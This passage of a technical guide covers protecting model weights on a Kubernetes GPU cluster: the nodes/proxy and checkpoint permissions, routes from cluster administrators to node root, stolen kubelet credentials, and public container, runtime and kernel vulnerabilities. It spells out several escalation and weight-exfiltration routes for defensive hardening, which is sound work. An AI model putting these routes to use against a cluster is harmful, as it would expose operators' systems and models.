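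Restricting the port doesn't close the route through the API server. Helton tested that route with a POST request, which failed, but the test doesn't show whether a WebSocket request would fail too. An engineer who hasn't tested this on her own version should assume that an account with "get" on nodes/proxy can run commands by either route. Elastic's rule searches the audit log for requests on the API-server route and ignores the usual monitoring paths, so it can help find accounts that still use that permission.

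The last step is an admission rule that rejects new grants. It needs to check ClusterRoles for nodes/proxy and the wildcards. It also needs to check ClusterRoleBindings, because someone could bind a new account to an old role that already contains the right. A binding includes its role's name but not the role's permissions, so a simple rule needs a list of the roles that nobody may bind. Policy tools such as Kyverno and OPA Gatekeeper can enforce both checks.

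The rule is harder for a cluster administrator to delete if it is kept in the admission files that Kubernetes 1.37 supports. According to Kubernetes (2026), the API server enforces the rules in these files as soon as it starts, and keeps the previous rules if an update is invalid.

### One monitoring account and 16 model servers

The monitoring DaemonSet in the example runs 20 pods under one service account. The earlier count of identities with a path to the weights assumed that this account had no dangerous rights. Suppose instead that it came with a typical chart and that its ClusterRole contains this rule:

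```yaml
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["nodes/proxy"]
  verbs: ["get"]
```

Each of the 20 nodes then holds a token for an account that every kubelet in the cluster accepts. An attacker who takes over one monitoring pod can run commands in all 16 model servers, even if that pod is on one of the 4 nodes without a server. So can anyone who can read a monitoring pod's token or create a pod under its service account. Root on a single node would otherwise expose one server, but with this token it exposes all of them.

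The agent needs only measurements and resource statistics, so the engineer changes the rule:

```yaml
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["nodes/metrics", "nodes/stats"]
  verbs: ["get"]
```

Both rights predate fine-grained authorization, so the new rule also works on older nodes. The table shows what the token allows under each rule.

| Action with the monitoring token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
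| Read measurements through the API server | Allowed | Refused |
| Read measurements directly from the kubelet | Refused | Allowed |
| List the pods on a node | Allowed | Refused |
| Run a command in a model server | Allowed over WebSocket | Refused |
| Model servers within reach | 16 | 0 |

The first two rows show why changing only the role can break monitoring. The kubelet checks only nodes/metrics for its measurements and doesn't fall back on nodes/proxy, so an agent with the old rule must have been using the API server. The engineer should point the agent at port 10250 on its own node, grant the new rights, confirm that measurements arrive from all 20 nodes, and then remove nodes/proxy. The cluster is no more exposed than before during the few minutes when both rules apply.

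The kubelets may still allow access under the old permission for up to five minutes after the change, because they cache earlier authorization decisions. After that, the engineer can run `kubectl auth can-i get nodes --subresource=proxy` as the monitoring account, including its groups, and the command should return "no". If the company suspects that someone has copied a token, it should also delete the 20 pods, which invalidates their tokens at the API server.

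If the agent also has to list pods, the engineer can add nodes/pods after checking that the model servers' manifests contain no keys.

### Checkpoints of a container's memory

The kubelet can also save the complete state of a running container to a file. The feature was designed to let forensic investigators examine a copy of a suspicious container while the original kept running. Kubernetes' *Kubelet Checkpoint API* lists it as beta and on by default since version 1.30. It works only if the container runtime supports it and the node has CRIU, an open-source tool for saving and restoring processes.

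The kubelet passes the request to the container runtime, which passes it to a lower-level program such as runc. That program then runs CRIU, according to CRIU's documentation. CRIU injects a small piece of code into each process and writes that process's memory to disk. The resulting archive in /var/lib/kubelet/checkpoints contains everything the container held in host memory.

A direct request to the kubelet needs "create" on nodes/checkpoint. One of the two path tables in the Kubernetes reference omits this right, but the kubelet code that Helton quotes includes it. An account with "create" on nodes/proxy can probably make the same request through the API server, which forwards the request under its own identity. Kubernetes' *KEP-2008*, the proposal for the feature, says the separate right should block this route. However, the API server's built-in role now includes nodes/checkpoint, so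 the kubelet would accept the forwarded request, and a reviewer should count both rights.

The request creates the archive but doesn't return its contents. The runtime is supposed to make the file readable only by root on the node. A root container with a hostPath mount of /var/lib/kubelet could usually also read it. Once someone copies the archive, the permissions on the copy determine who can read that copy. The kubelet doesn't delete old archives, so a checkpoint made during an investigation can remain on the disk or in a backup for months.

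Whether a checkpoint captures the weights in GPU memory depends on the software installed on the node, because CRIU needs a plugin for each type of device. *KEP-2008*, whose last dated entry is from February 2024, says that a plugin existed for AMD GPUs and that checkpoints of containers with other GPUs would fail with an error. On a node without support for CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU programming platform, checkpointing a model server that is using an NVIDIA GPU should therefore still fail, and the weights stay out of the archive.

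NVIDIA has since released a tool called cuda-checkpoint, and CRIU has included a plugin for it since version 4.0. The tool pauses the process's work on the GPU and copies its GPU memory into host memory, where CRIU saves it with the rest of the process's state. If this succeeds on a server in the example, the archive contains all 140 GB of weights in usable form. The node needs enough free host memory for the copy and enough disk space for the archive. Finishing within the default two-minute limit would require a disk that writes about 1.2 GB per second, but the caller can ask for more time.

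Early versions of NVIDIA's tool didn't support memory shared between processes, which many servers use when they split a model across GPUs. A 140 GB model needs at least two 80 GB GPUs, so a checkpoint of the example's servers might fail. This is a software limitation rather than a security control, and an update could remove it. An engineer should test this by checkpointing a test model on one of the 4 spare nodes, using the same driver and CRIU versions as production.

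If nobody needs checkpoints on the GPU nodes, the operator can turn off the ContainerCheckpoint feature gate in each kubelet's settings. The endpoint then returns a "not found" error, but investigators lose a way to examine a compromised server. An operator who keeps the feature should restrict nodes/checkpoint to incident responders and delete each archive after use. Audit entries at the "Request" level are more useful here than for exec, because nodes/checkpoint covers only this operation, but they still don't show which container the caller saved.

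None of these measures covers the PodCheckpoint objects that Kubernetes 1.37 introduced. The kubelet starts a checkpoint when it finds a new PodCheckpoint for a pod on its node, so the user never connects to port 10250 and needs no permissions on nodes. Kubernetes instead requires the "create" verb on PodCheckpoint objects to take a checkpoint and a separate "restore" verb to start a pod from one. If a later version adds GPU support, a checkpoint of a model server could contain the full weights. Operators should decide who may create and restore checkpoints in the "inference" namespace before they turn the feature on.

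## Limiting root access to the nodes

Someone who is root on a GPU node can reach the model server there without exec or the kubelet's port. Each of the 5 administrators in the example can become root on any of the 20 nodes through Kubernetes. Other people may be able to do the same without Kubernetes rights, through the machines the cluster runs on.

### How cluster-admin becomes root

A cluster administrator can create a privileged pod with hostPID and name the node it should run on. If admission control would refuse the pod, the administrator can relax a namespace's labels, use an exempt namespace or delete the policy.

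Admission webhooks and policies stored as API objects can't prevent their own deletion. Kubernetes exempts changes to admission configuration from them, because a faulty policy could otherwise block its own repair. Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* lists this "self-protection gap" among the reasons for keeping policies in files on the API server's disk. Nobody can see or change these file-based policies through the API. They also apply to changes in admission configuration, so they can protect API-based policies from deletion.

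Kubernetes presents this as a guarantee that a cluster administrator can't remove baseline policies. The guarantee helps only if the administrator can't edit the files and the rules leave no other way to root. The project's example policy, which rejects privileged containers, has three gaps that an operator should close before relying on it:

- It exempts kube-system, where a cluster administrator can create pods. On many self-managed clusters, the API server runs as a pod on a control-plane machine, so a privileged pod there could edit the policy files.
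- It checks only the "privileged" setting and accepts hostPID, writable hostPath mounts and dangerous capabilities.
- Its condition covers ephemeral containers, but the rule matches only requests to "pods", so it misses debug containers added to running pods.

The Kubernetes documentation lists mounted ConfigMaps as one way to put the files on disk, but a cluster administrator can edit a ConfigMap stored in the same cluster. Each API server also loads its own copy of the files, so a server with an outdated copy may accept pods that the others refuse. Operators can find such differences by comparing a hash in the servers' metrics.

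Clusters running a version before 1.36 may have another route to root, which requires only the right to create pods. The gitRepo volume type, which copies a code repository into a pod, allowed attackers to run code as root on a node, according to InfoQ (2026). Version 1.36 removed it permanently. The Restricted standard rejects gitRepo volumes but Baseline doesn't, so an older cluster that enforces only Baseline needs a separate rule to block them.

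### What kubectl debug creates on a node

The `kubectl debug` command can also target a node, where it creates a pod and opens a shell in it. RBAC has no separate right for this, so anyone who can create pods can use the command if admission control accepts the pod's settings. The profiles below follow the Kubernetes proposal KEP-1441.

| Profile | Settings of the pod on the node | Access to the node |
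|---|---|---|
| general (default) | Host namespaces, the node's file system at /host | Root in practice |
| sysadmin | Host namespaces, privileged container | Root |
| netadmin | Host namespaces, CAP_NET_ADMIN and CAP_NET_RAW | Network and process list, and possibly the memory of processes with the same user |
| baseline | Its own namespaces, no host mounts | Same as an ordinary pod |
| restricted | As baseline, with a non-root user and no capabilities | Same as an ordinary pod |

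Under the general profile, a node debugging container normally runs as root and can write to the node's mounted file system. Unless a security module such as SELinux blocks it, someone in the container can change files that the node's own root processes will later run. This access is easy to underestimate because the Kubernetes guide to node debugging notes that the pod isn't privileged, that it may fail to read some process information, and that using chroot to switch into the node's file system fails.

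The sysadmin profile also gives full use of the container runtime. raesene (2025), a container security researcher, compared it with the older "legacy" profile. Under legacy, containerd's client could download images but couldn't start a container, because it lacked permission to mount a file system. Under sysadmin, it could do both. The restriction under legacy came from the environment where the client ran, so a reviewer shouldn't count it as protection for the runtime's socket. raesene also notes that an attacker could hide tools in a container started this way. Such a container has no pod object in Kubernetes, but it appears in the runtime's own list on the node.

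In a namespace that enforces Baseline, the API server rejects debugging pods with the general, sysadmin or netadmin profile. In namespaces that allow them, these pods remain after the session until someone deletes them. Their names begin with "node-debugger-", so a reviewer can search for any that remain.

Engineers who only need a node's logs may not need a debug pod. PerfectScale's *Kubernetes 1.36 Release* describes Node Log Query, which became stable in that version, as a replacement for SSH and privileged debug pods. However, engineers usually call it through the API server's node proxy, which requires "get" on nodes/proxy, and that permission also allows command execution. Sending node logs to a central store avoids granting that permission.

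### What root on a node controls

Root can lift most of a container's restrictions, load a kernel module or restart the machine with a different kernel. It can also have the runtime start a process inside the server's container, or change the server's program before it next starts. Kernel lockdown mode, which stops root from altering the running kernel, and a requirement for signed modules block some of these actions, but neither normally stops root from reading the server's memory through the ordinary tracing interface.

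An attacker with root can also stop the node's security agents or feed them false data. The API server's audit log is on another machine, out of their reach, but it doesn't record what they do locally on the node. A reviewer should therefore treat every route to root on a GPU node as a route to the weights.

### Routes outside Kubernetes RBAC

| Route | Who often has it | How it leads to root | How to narrow it |
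|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud rights over instances | Cloud administrators, infrastructure pipelines | A changed start-up script runs as root at the next boot, and some clouds offer remote commands | Put the nodes in their own cloud account and require approval for changes |
| Cloud rights over disks | The same people, backup systems | A copied disk can expose cached weights and the kubelet's credentials, and an altered disk gives root | Restrict copying and attaching, and encrypt cached weights |
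| SSH | On-call engineers | Direct login | Remove permanent keys |
| Node image | Anyone who can merge changes to it | Its programs run as root on every new node | Require a second reviewer and signed images |
| Configuration management | Administrators of the central server | Its agent on each node runs instructions as root | Leave it out of finished images, or require approval |
| Static pod directory | Anyone who can write to it | The kubelet starts any pod defined there | Turn it off on nodes that don't use it |
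| Container runtime socket | Root and any group given access | The runtime can start a privileged container | Limit the socket to root |
| etcd | Control-plane administrators | Pod definitions written there skip the API server's checks | Allow only the API server to connect |

People with cloud rights are the easiest to miss because they may not appear in any RoleBinding. The reviewer should list everyone who can change an instance, its disks or its start-up script, or who can grant themselves the right to do so. The list should include the infrastructure pipeline for the same reason that the RBAC inventory includes the release pipeline. A new start-up script usually takes effect only after a restart, so the company should investigate any unexplained restart of a GPU node.

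Kubernetes (2018) describes write access to etcd as "equivalent to gaining root on the entire cluster". Etcd backups deserve similar protection, because someone who can alter a backup before it is restored can add objects to the cluster.

Static pods can also be hidden from the Kubernetes API server. The kubelet normally creates a "mirror" object so that the API server lists the pod. If the API server rejects the mirror, for example because its namespace doesn't exist, the pod still runs on the node but doesn't appear in kubectl. Comparing the runtime's list of containers with the API server's list of pods reveals the hidden pod, if the node can be trusted.

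### What a stolen kubelet credential allows

Someone with root on a node can copy the kubelet's API server credential and use it from another machine. To limit the damage, the Node authorizer restricts which requests a kubelet can make, and the NodeRestriction admission plugin lets it modify only its own node and pods. The table draws on Kubernetes' *Using Node Authorization* and assumes that the credential comes from one of the 20 GPU nodes.

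| Request | With both controls | Without NodeRestriction |
|---|---|---|
| Read Secrets and volume objects that pods on the node use | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read other Secrets | Refused | Refused |
| Read pods on other nodes | Refused | Refused |
| Get tokens for service accounts of pods on the node | Allowed | Allowed |
| Change the node's own status | Allowed | Allowed |
| Change other nodes or their pods | Refused | Allowed |
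| Create an ordinary pod | Refused | Allowed |

The last row shows why NodeRestriction is essential. Without it, a thief with one kubelet credential could spread from one node to all 20 by creating privileged pods on the others, if the remaining admission rules accept them. The limit on reading pods became stable in Kubernetes 1.34. On older versions without it, the credential may expose every pod definition in the cluster, including any keys written in environment variables.

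If the decryption key is in a Secret, a kubelet credential stolen from one of the 16 nodes with a model server gives access to it, although root on that node could already find the key in memory. A credential from one of the 4 other nodes doesn't give access to the key unless a pod there uses the same Secret. The thief gains access as soon as the scheduler places a model server on that node, and can encourage this by reporting free GPUs. An operator can prevent this by restricting model servers to nodes with a label that starts with "node-restriction.kubernetes.io/", which NodeRestriction stops kubelets from setting.

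Tokens from other pods on the node may grant more access than the kubelet's credential. Google Cloud warns about workloads that can modify themselves, because an attacker on the node could switch such a workload to a more powerful service account in the same namespace. Google's Policy Controller has a rule that blocks this.

The Node authorizer and NodeRestriction apply only to kubelets whose credentials are in the group system:nodes and have a username that names the node. Other kubelets get their rights elsewhere, usually from a broad role. An old binding that gives system:nodes more access also bypasses the Node authorizer's limits, because RBAC can only add rights. The reviewer should look for such a binding and check the username of every kubelet.

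A stolen node certificate still works after the operator deletes the Node object, so the thief can register the node again and may be able to renew the certificate before it expires. An admission rule can refuse all changes from the certificate's username, including certificate requests, but it can't refuse reads because Kubernetes doesn't apply admission control to them. The operator should therefore also remove every pod assigned to the old node and give the replacement node a new name, so that the stolen certificate no longer gives access to any Secrets.

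### Who holds root under each type of cluster

| Choice | What it takes away | Who still holds root | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed nodes (GKE Autopilot) | Node login and most privileged pods | Google, and privileged workloads on an allowlist | Less choice of node software |
| Operating system without a shell | SSH and local login | Holders of its management credentials, and anyone who can create a privileged pod | Different debugging tools |
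| Bare metal | The cloud provider's access to the machine | The company's administrators, and people with access to the hardware | The company must secure the hardware |
| Separate inference cluster | Access for administrators of other clusters | Its own administrators and those of its cloud account | A second cluster to run |

Autopilot is a mode of GKE in which Google manages the nodes. Google Cloud's *Move-in ready Kubernetes security with GKE Autopilot* says Autopilot prevents unauthorised access and changes to nodes through SSH, privileged volumes, webhooks and the certificates API. It also protects kube-system. Customers can use hostPath only to read /var/log, according to Google Cloud's *GKE Autopilot security measures*, but they can turn off seccomp for a pod.

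The restriction on privileged pods has exceptions. Google Cloud's *Run privileged open source workloads on GKE Autopilot* describes allowlists that admit chosen workloads from partners and open-source projects. According to Speedscale's installation guide, a customer can also get its own allowlist after a one-time eligibility request to Google, which takes about a week. Speedscale's traffic-capture agent needs one. A reviewer should find out who can install allowlists and who can run commands in the pods they admit.

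Autopilot removes the easy routes from cluster-admin to root, but Google doesn't promise that these limits will hold against a customer's own pods. Google Cloud states that access from a pod to the node's virtual machine "is not considered a security boundary" in Autopilot. The boundary is the virtual machine itself, which serves a single customer. A company therefore shouldn't rely on Autopilot to keep out a determined administrator.

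Operating systems without a shell change how administrators reach the node. Talos Linux has no SSH and is managed through an API, so anyone with an administrator certificate can change the machine's configuration. AWS's Bottlerocket omits a normal shell but offers an optional "admin container" that provides root access. Both can run privileged pods, so neither protects the weights from a cluster administrator unless admission control blocks those pods. They do eliminate SSH keys as a route to the node and leave fewer tools there for an attacker.

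On bare metal, the company doesn't rely on a cloud provider's staff, but it takes on their responsibilities. Most servers have a management controller, a small separate computer that can restart the machine or boot it from another disk. Anyone with access to the controller can usually become root. Secure boot and disk encryption make this harder, particularly if the controller can't change the boot settings. The company also controls the API server's disk, so it can use file-based admission rules without waiting for a provider to offer them.

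If inference runs on a separate cluster, the three administrators who mainly support other teams can keep cluster-admin on the cluster without model servers. The four spare GPU nodes could move there. The separation works only if the two clusters don't share SSH keys, a node image pipeline or cloud administrators.

### Splitting the administrators' authority

A company can divide control among three groups, one for the admission files and control-plane machines, one for node images and the cloud account, and one for the key service. The cluster's daily operators can keep cluster-admin but belong to none of these groups. The image group could still put a program in the node image that copies weights from memory after a legitimate server has received the key, so each group's changes need approval from someone in another group. If the key service also checks an attestation of the node's software,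 a node running an unapproved image won't receive the key.

A useful test is to assume that an operator with cluster-admin turns hostile and can edit every admission policy in the API.

| What the operator tries | Policies stored in the API | Policies stored in files |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a policy and creates a privileged pod | Succeeds | Refused |
| Changes the image of a GPU-support DaemonSet | Succeeds | Refused if the rule checks image digests |
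| Runs a command in a GPU-support pod with exec | Succeeds | Refused only if a rule covers exec |
| Sends the command directly to the kubelet | Succeeds | Succeeds unless a firewall blocks the port |
| Joins a personal machine to the cluster as a node | Succeeds | Refused only if rules cover node credentials |
| Reads the decryption key from a Secret | Succeeds | Succeeds |

A cluster administrator can issue node credentials to a machine on which they are already root, join it to the cluster, and have a model server start there. This path is easy to overlook because it leaves the existing nodes alone. The admission files have to restrict certificate approvals and the bootstrap tokens that new nodes use to join. A firewall that admits only known machines to the node network adds a second barrier.

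Admission rules cannot stop the operator from reading a Secret. An external key service closes that path only if it requires more than a service-account token. The three groups therefore limit who can become root, but protecting the weights from a cluster administrator needs further changes.

Limiting root access also slows repairs. For example, an invalid policy file prevents an API server from starting, and someone then needs access to the server's disk to fix the file. For such repairs, the company can keep an emergency login that takes two people to open and alerts everyone else when they use it.

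### The five administrators' routes to root

Suppose all 5 administrators in the example have cluster-admin and can log in over SSH to every machine, including the control plane. Two of them also control the cloud account and build the node image. The table shows how many administrators, acting alone, could become root by each route as the company adds four measures in order.

| Route | Start | Remove SSH | Move pod rules into files | Restrict exec, the kubelet and new nodes | Require a second person for cloud and image changes |
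|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New privileged or debug pod | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Existing GPU-support pod | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Own machine joined as a node | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| SSH | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud account, including control-plane machines | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Node image | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Administrators with at least one route | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The first two measures don't reduce the number of administrators who can become root, because each of the five still has another way to do so. A company that took only those two measures would do much of the work for little benefit. It has to remove SSH access first, because anyone who can log in to a control-plane machine can edit the policy files.

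Reducing the number of administrators with a route to root from five to two takes less work if the three who support other teams give up cluster-admin, as in the earlier inventory. Removing SSH then leaves those three without a route. Blocking the other two still requires the remaining measures, because each has both cluster-admin and the cloud account.

The fourth measure needs a third approver. If the two administrators who can make changes are the only people who can approve each other's, the company would have to delay an urgent driver update or suspend the rule when one of them is ill. One of the other three administrators could be allowed to approve changes but not make them. Two people acting together could still become root, and so could the cloud provider.

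## Containing a compromised workload on a GPU node

An outside attacker usually has only code running in one container, with no login, role binding or cloud account. If that container is the model server's, the attacker already has the weights. An attacker in another pod on the same node has to break out to the node first. An attacker in any pod in the cluster may also be able to use the pod's service-account token to reach the weights through the API server. Each case needs its own defences, and even a strong sandbox does very little if it is applied to the wrong pod.

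### A compromised model server

Model servers accept requests from many users and parse complicated input, so they have the same kinds of flaws as other network software. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the security company Wiz, describes a chain of flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's open-source inference server. Triton's Python backend runs model code in a separate process and exchanges data with it through a named region of shared memory. An error message could reveal that name to a client. Triton also lets clients pass data through their own shared memory, and it didn't check whether the region a client named belonged to the client or to Triton. A client who had the leaked name could therefore read and change the backend's private memory. Wiz concluded that an attacker without credentials could then run code in the server, and it lists model theft first among the consequences.

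NVIDIA fixed the chain (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334) in version 25.07 on 4 August 2025, about 11 weeks after Wiz reported it. Two more memory flaws, CVE-2025-23310 and CVE-2025-23311, affected versions up to 25.06. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) says that a remote attacker could use them to crash the service and that code execution is also a realistic outcome. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025) describes another flaw, which an attacker can exploit without authentication and combine with others to run code as root.

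vLLM, another widely used open-source server, has had similar problems. The project's advisory for CVE-2025-62164 describes a flaw in the handling of embeddings (numerical input that a user can send in place of text), which could corrupt the server's memory. Version 0.11.1 fixed it. The advisory for CVE-2026-22778, fixed in 0.14.1, again involves an error message that revealed too much. The message contained a memory address, which made it much easier to exploit a separate flaw in a library that decodes images and video.

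Container isolation doesn't protect the weights from any of these flaws, because the attacker never has to leave the container. Encrypted VM memory doesn't either. Asad and colleagues list bugs in the workload among the attacks that their confidential design doesn't address. The useful defences limit what reaches the server and what can leave it:

- A gateway can authenticate users and pass on only the types of request they need. If it had blocked Triton's shared-memory functions, the chain that Wiz found should have failed.
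- A separate pod without the weights can decode images and video, so that a flaw in a decoder exposes only the user's file.
- A network policy can limit the server's outgoing connections to the key service and the weights storage. The server's storage credential should be read-only, or an attacker could write a decrypted copy of the model to the same storage.

An attacker can still send the weights out in responses to their own requests, so the gateway should also limit how fast it sends response data. A server that generates 5,000 tokens per second produces roughly 20 KB of text per second, plus formatting, so a limit of 1 MB per second leaves ample room for normal traffic. At that limit, copying 140 GB would take about 39 hours, compared with two minutes at the full speed of a 10-gigabit connection. This gives operators time to act on an alert about unusually large responses.

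### Why GPU containers are easier to escape from

Unlike an ordinary container, a container with a GPU needs device files for the hardware, driver libraries that match the node's driver, and sometimes other mounts. On most nodes, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit provides these through hooks, programs that the container runtime starts at fixed points during container setup. The hooks run with high privileges on the node and work on a file system that comes from the image, so whoever built the image controls some of the input to a root-level program.

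Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in one such hook. Hooks of that type inherit environment variables from the container image unless the configuration prevents it, and NVIDIA's configuration didn't. A malicious image could set a variable that made the hook load the attacker's code and run it as root on the node. The other flaws in the table are race conditions, in which an attacker changes a file after the toolkit checks it but before the toolkit uses it.

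| Flaw | Type of fault | Last affected toolkit version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Race condition that exposes the node's file system | 1.16.1 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | Race condition of the same kind | 1.17.3 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | Hook accepts environment variables from the image | 1.17.7 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Race condition | 1.19.0 |

According to AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, CVE-2024-0132 doesn't affect containers that get their GPUs through the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard way to describe the devices and mounts a container needs. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) reports that CVE-2025-23359 also affects the toolkit's default configuration. The most recent of the four, CVE-2026-24260, became public on 1 July 2026 and also affects GPU Operator versions up to 26.3.1, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026). Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists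 no workaround that meets the company's criteria, so operators have to update to toolkit 1.19.1.

Administrators who can't update yet can turn off the hook to mitigate CVE-2025-23266. Wiz lists GPU Operator 25.3.1 as affected, but SC Media, citing NVIDIA's bulletin, gives 25.3.0 as the last affected version, so anyone running 25.3.1 should check their toolkit version. SC Media also reports Wiz's estimate that 37% of cloud environments could be vulnerable. Wiz sells cloud security software, but its estimate is based on more than 100,000 environments, and the toolkit is hard to avoid on NVIDIA hardware.

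GPU containers also have direct access to the GPU driver, a large module in the node's kernel. A memory-safety bug in the driver could give a container control of the node even if the toolkit has no flaws.

### Runtime flaws that need a malicious image or pod

The toolkit flaws take effect while a container starts, so an attacker needs control over the image or the pod's manifest to exploit them. Breaking into a running program usually isn't enough. The same is true of three flaws in runc, which CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) calls the default low-level runtime for Docker, Podman and Kubernetes.

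*runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) explains three such attacks. Runc has to hide or replace some sensitive files before a container's program starts. If an attacker swaps one of the files involved for a link at the right moment, runc acts on the link's target instead. That target can be a node-wide kernel setting that lets the attacker gain root on the node.

| Flaw | What an attacker can redirect | Affected versions | What helps besides an update |
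|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-31133 | The mount that hides sensitive files | All known | User namespaces, running as non-root |
| CVE-2025-52565 | The mount for the container's console | 1.0.0-rc3 and later | User namespaces, running as non-root |
| CVE-2025-52881 | Runc's own writes to kernel files | All known | Running runc itself without root |

Runc versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 fix all three vulnerabilities. AppArmor or SELinux alone can block some of these attacks, but CVE-2025-52881 lets an attacker bypass both, so neither is dependable when the vulnerabilities are combined. NVIDIA doesn't support user namespaces for GPU pods, so the remaining mitigation for most GPU jobs is to run as non-root, as the Restricted standard requires. But runc itself normally runs as root on a Kubernetes node, so only the update reliably fixes CVE-2025-52881.

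The severity score of 7.3 probably understates the risk for a cluster, because Sarai calculated it for runc alone and expects a much higher score for Kubernetes. The alternative runtimes crun and youki appeared to have similar flaws, so switching to one of them wouldn't have been a safe substitute for updating runc.

Containerd, the program that calls runc on many nodes, had its own set of flaws in June 2026. Karp (2026), in *[containerd] Patch releases*, announced the fixes. Four of the five matter for model weights:

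- CVE-2026-53488: containerd copied labels from an image to the container without checking them, and a plug-in that used those labels could then run a command on the node.
- CVE-2026-53492: when containerd restored a container from a checkpoint, it trusted the device settings stored in the checkpoint. An attacker could add devices and mounts from the node, if the node used CDI and had a matching entry.
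- CVE-2026-50195: a crafted checkpoint could put a malicious image in the node's cache under another image's name.
- CVE-2026-53489: a checkpoint could make "kubectl logs" return a file from the node.

CDI avoided CVE-2024-0132 but is a condition for CVE-2026-53492, so an operator can't treat either way of attaching GPUs as the safe one.

The cache flaw is the most troublesome for a model server because the attacker doesn't need to escape the container. If a batch job plants an image under the server's image name, the next server to start on that node may run the attacker's program with the server's volumes, key and service account. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* advise operators to set critical workloads to check the registry at every start. Naming the server's image by digest should also prevent the substitution.

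Containerd versions 2.3.2, 2.2.5 and 2.1.9 fix all five flaws. Operators of the older 2.0 and 1.7 series need 2.0.10 or 1.7.33, which fix the label flaw. Karp adds that, after updating, operators may have to recreate some containers restored from untrusted checkpoints, because these containers keep the settings the attacker added.

### Kernel flaws that need only running code

Kernel flaws are more dangerous because a compromised program can exploit them from inside a running container, without creating a pod or supplying an image. The best-known case of 2026 is Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a flaw in the kernel's encryption code that lets an ordinary process change the kernel's cached copy of any file it can read, four bytes at a time. Docker says the exploit works on every unpatched kernel shipped since 2017, even under the default security profiles. All containers on a node share this cache,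 so any that use the same file, for example from a shared image layer, get the changed version. A compromised container could therefore alter a program that the model server runs, as well as gain root.

*Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) demonstrated the route from a pod to root on a Kubernetes node. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) reported a working exploit in the wild, and Nebius' *[Security Advisory] CVE-2026-31431* warned the GPU cloud's customers that their managed Kubernetes clusters might be affected.

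More such flaws followed within weeks. Google Cloud records whether common defences worked against each one on its managed clusters. GKE Sandbox, in the last column, is Google's version of gVisor, which runs a container on a second kernel.

| Flaw | Default seccomp profile and no CAP_NET_ADMIN | GKE Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | Does not stop it | Stops it |
| DirtyFrag (CVE-2026-43284, CVE-2026-43500) | Stops one of two routes | Stops it |
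| Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300) | Partial protection | Stops it |
| CVE-2026-23351 and CVE-2026-23274 | Stops them | Stops them |
| Label and CDI flaws in containerd | Does not stop them | Does not stop them |

The table supports the Restricted standard, which requires a seccomp profile and rejects CAP_NET_ADMIN, but it also shows that a fully Restricted pod could have used Copy Fail. The last row is based on a note in Google Cloud's bulletin feed, *GKE*, that containerd processes the labels and device settings on the node before it starts the sandbox. The same probably holds for other sandboxes that containerd starts.

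Google published fixed node versions for its own operating system four days after its first bulletin on Copy Fail, but took nine weeks for Fragnesia, which affected only its Ubuntu nodes. The operator then has to restart every node, and each model server has to load its 140 GB again. Planning for a few such restarts a year may already be too little, because UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* also lists Dirty Decrypt, PinTheft and CIFSwitch for 2026.

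Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* cites 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of the year. That figure exaggerates the danger because the kernel project gives a CVE number to almost any bug fix, and most of those bugs don't help anyone escape from a container. The smaller number of working exploits is a better reason for concern, and is enough for Google Cloud to write that "container breakout vulnerabilities are very common" and to advise against relying on containers as a security boundary.

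### Tokens stolen from a pod

A service-account token is a file in the container, so anyone who can run code there can usually read it and then use it from any machine that can reach the API server. A stolen token is often useless, because a new service account has almost no rights until someone grants them. The dangerous tokens belong to monitoring agents with access to nodes/proxy, operators that manage other applications, and release pipelines that run their build jobs as pods in the cluster. A compromised build script in such a job could take the deployment account's token and use it to change all 16 model servers.

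The simplest defence is to stop Kubernetes from mounting unused service account tokens. An engineer can set `automountServiceAccountToken: false` on the service account or on the pod. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the pod's setting takes precedence, so a reviewer has to check the manifests as well as the accounts. An admission rule can reject pods that turn mounting back on. A few programs will usually fail at start-up because they expect a token, and the engineer then has to find out whether they need one.

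A model server normally has no reason to call the Kubernetes API, but it may need a token to identify itself to the key service. The manifest can request a separate token whose only audience is the key service, so the API server rejects it. An attacker in the model server could still present the token to the key service, but they already have the weights.

Kubernetes replaces automatically mounted tokens about once an hour, but by default the old ones stay valid for up to a year so that programs that never reload them keep working. Deleting the pod makes the API server reject its tokens, so deletion should be among the first steps after a suspected token theft.

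Removing a pod's Kubernetes token doesn't remove its access to cloud credentials. On many clouds, the pod can still get the node's credentials from the metadata service, and those credentials may let it read storage. The operator should block pods from reaching that service or use the cloud provider's system for giving each workload its own identity.

In September 2026, Google Cloud disclosed a missing permission check that let an attacker create identity tokens for service accounts in another customer's project. The attacker needed only the project's number and the name of a suitable service account. Google found no sign that anyone had used the flaw before it fixed its servers. A key service that relied only on a service account's identity could have released the decryption key without anyone compromising a pod.

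### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated nodes for model servers | An escaped neighbour's access to the server's memory, disk and image cache | DaemonSets on the same nodes, stolen tokens | GPUs that other jobs can't use |
| No mounted token | Use of the pod's Kubernetes rights | Cloud credentials, escapes | A few programs need changes |
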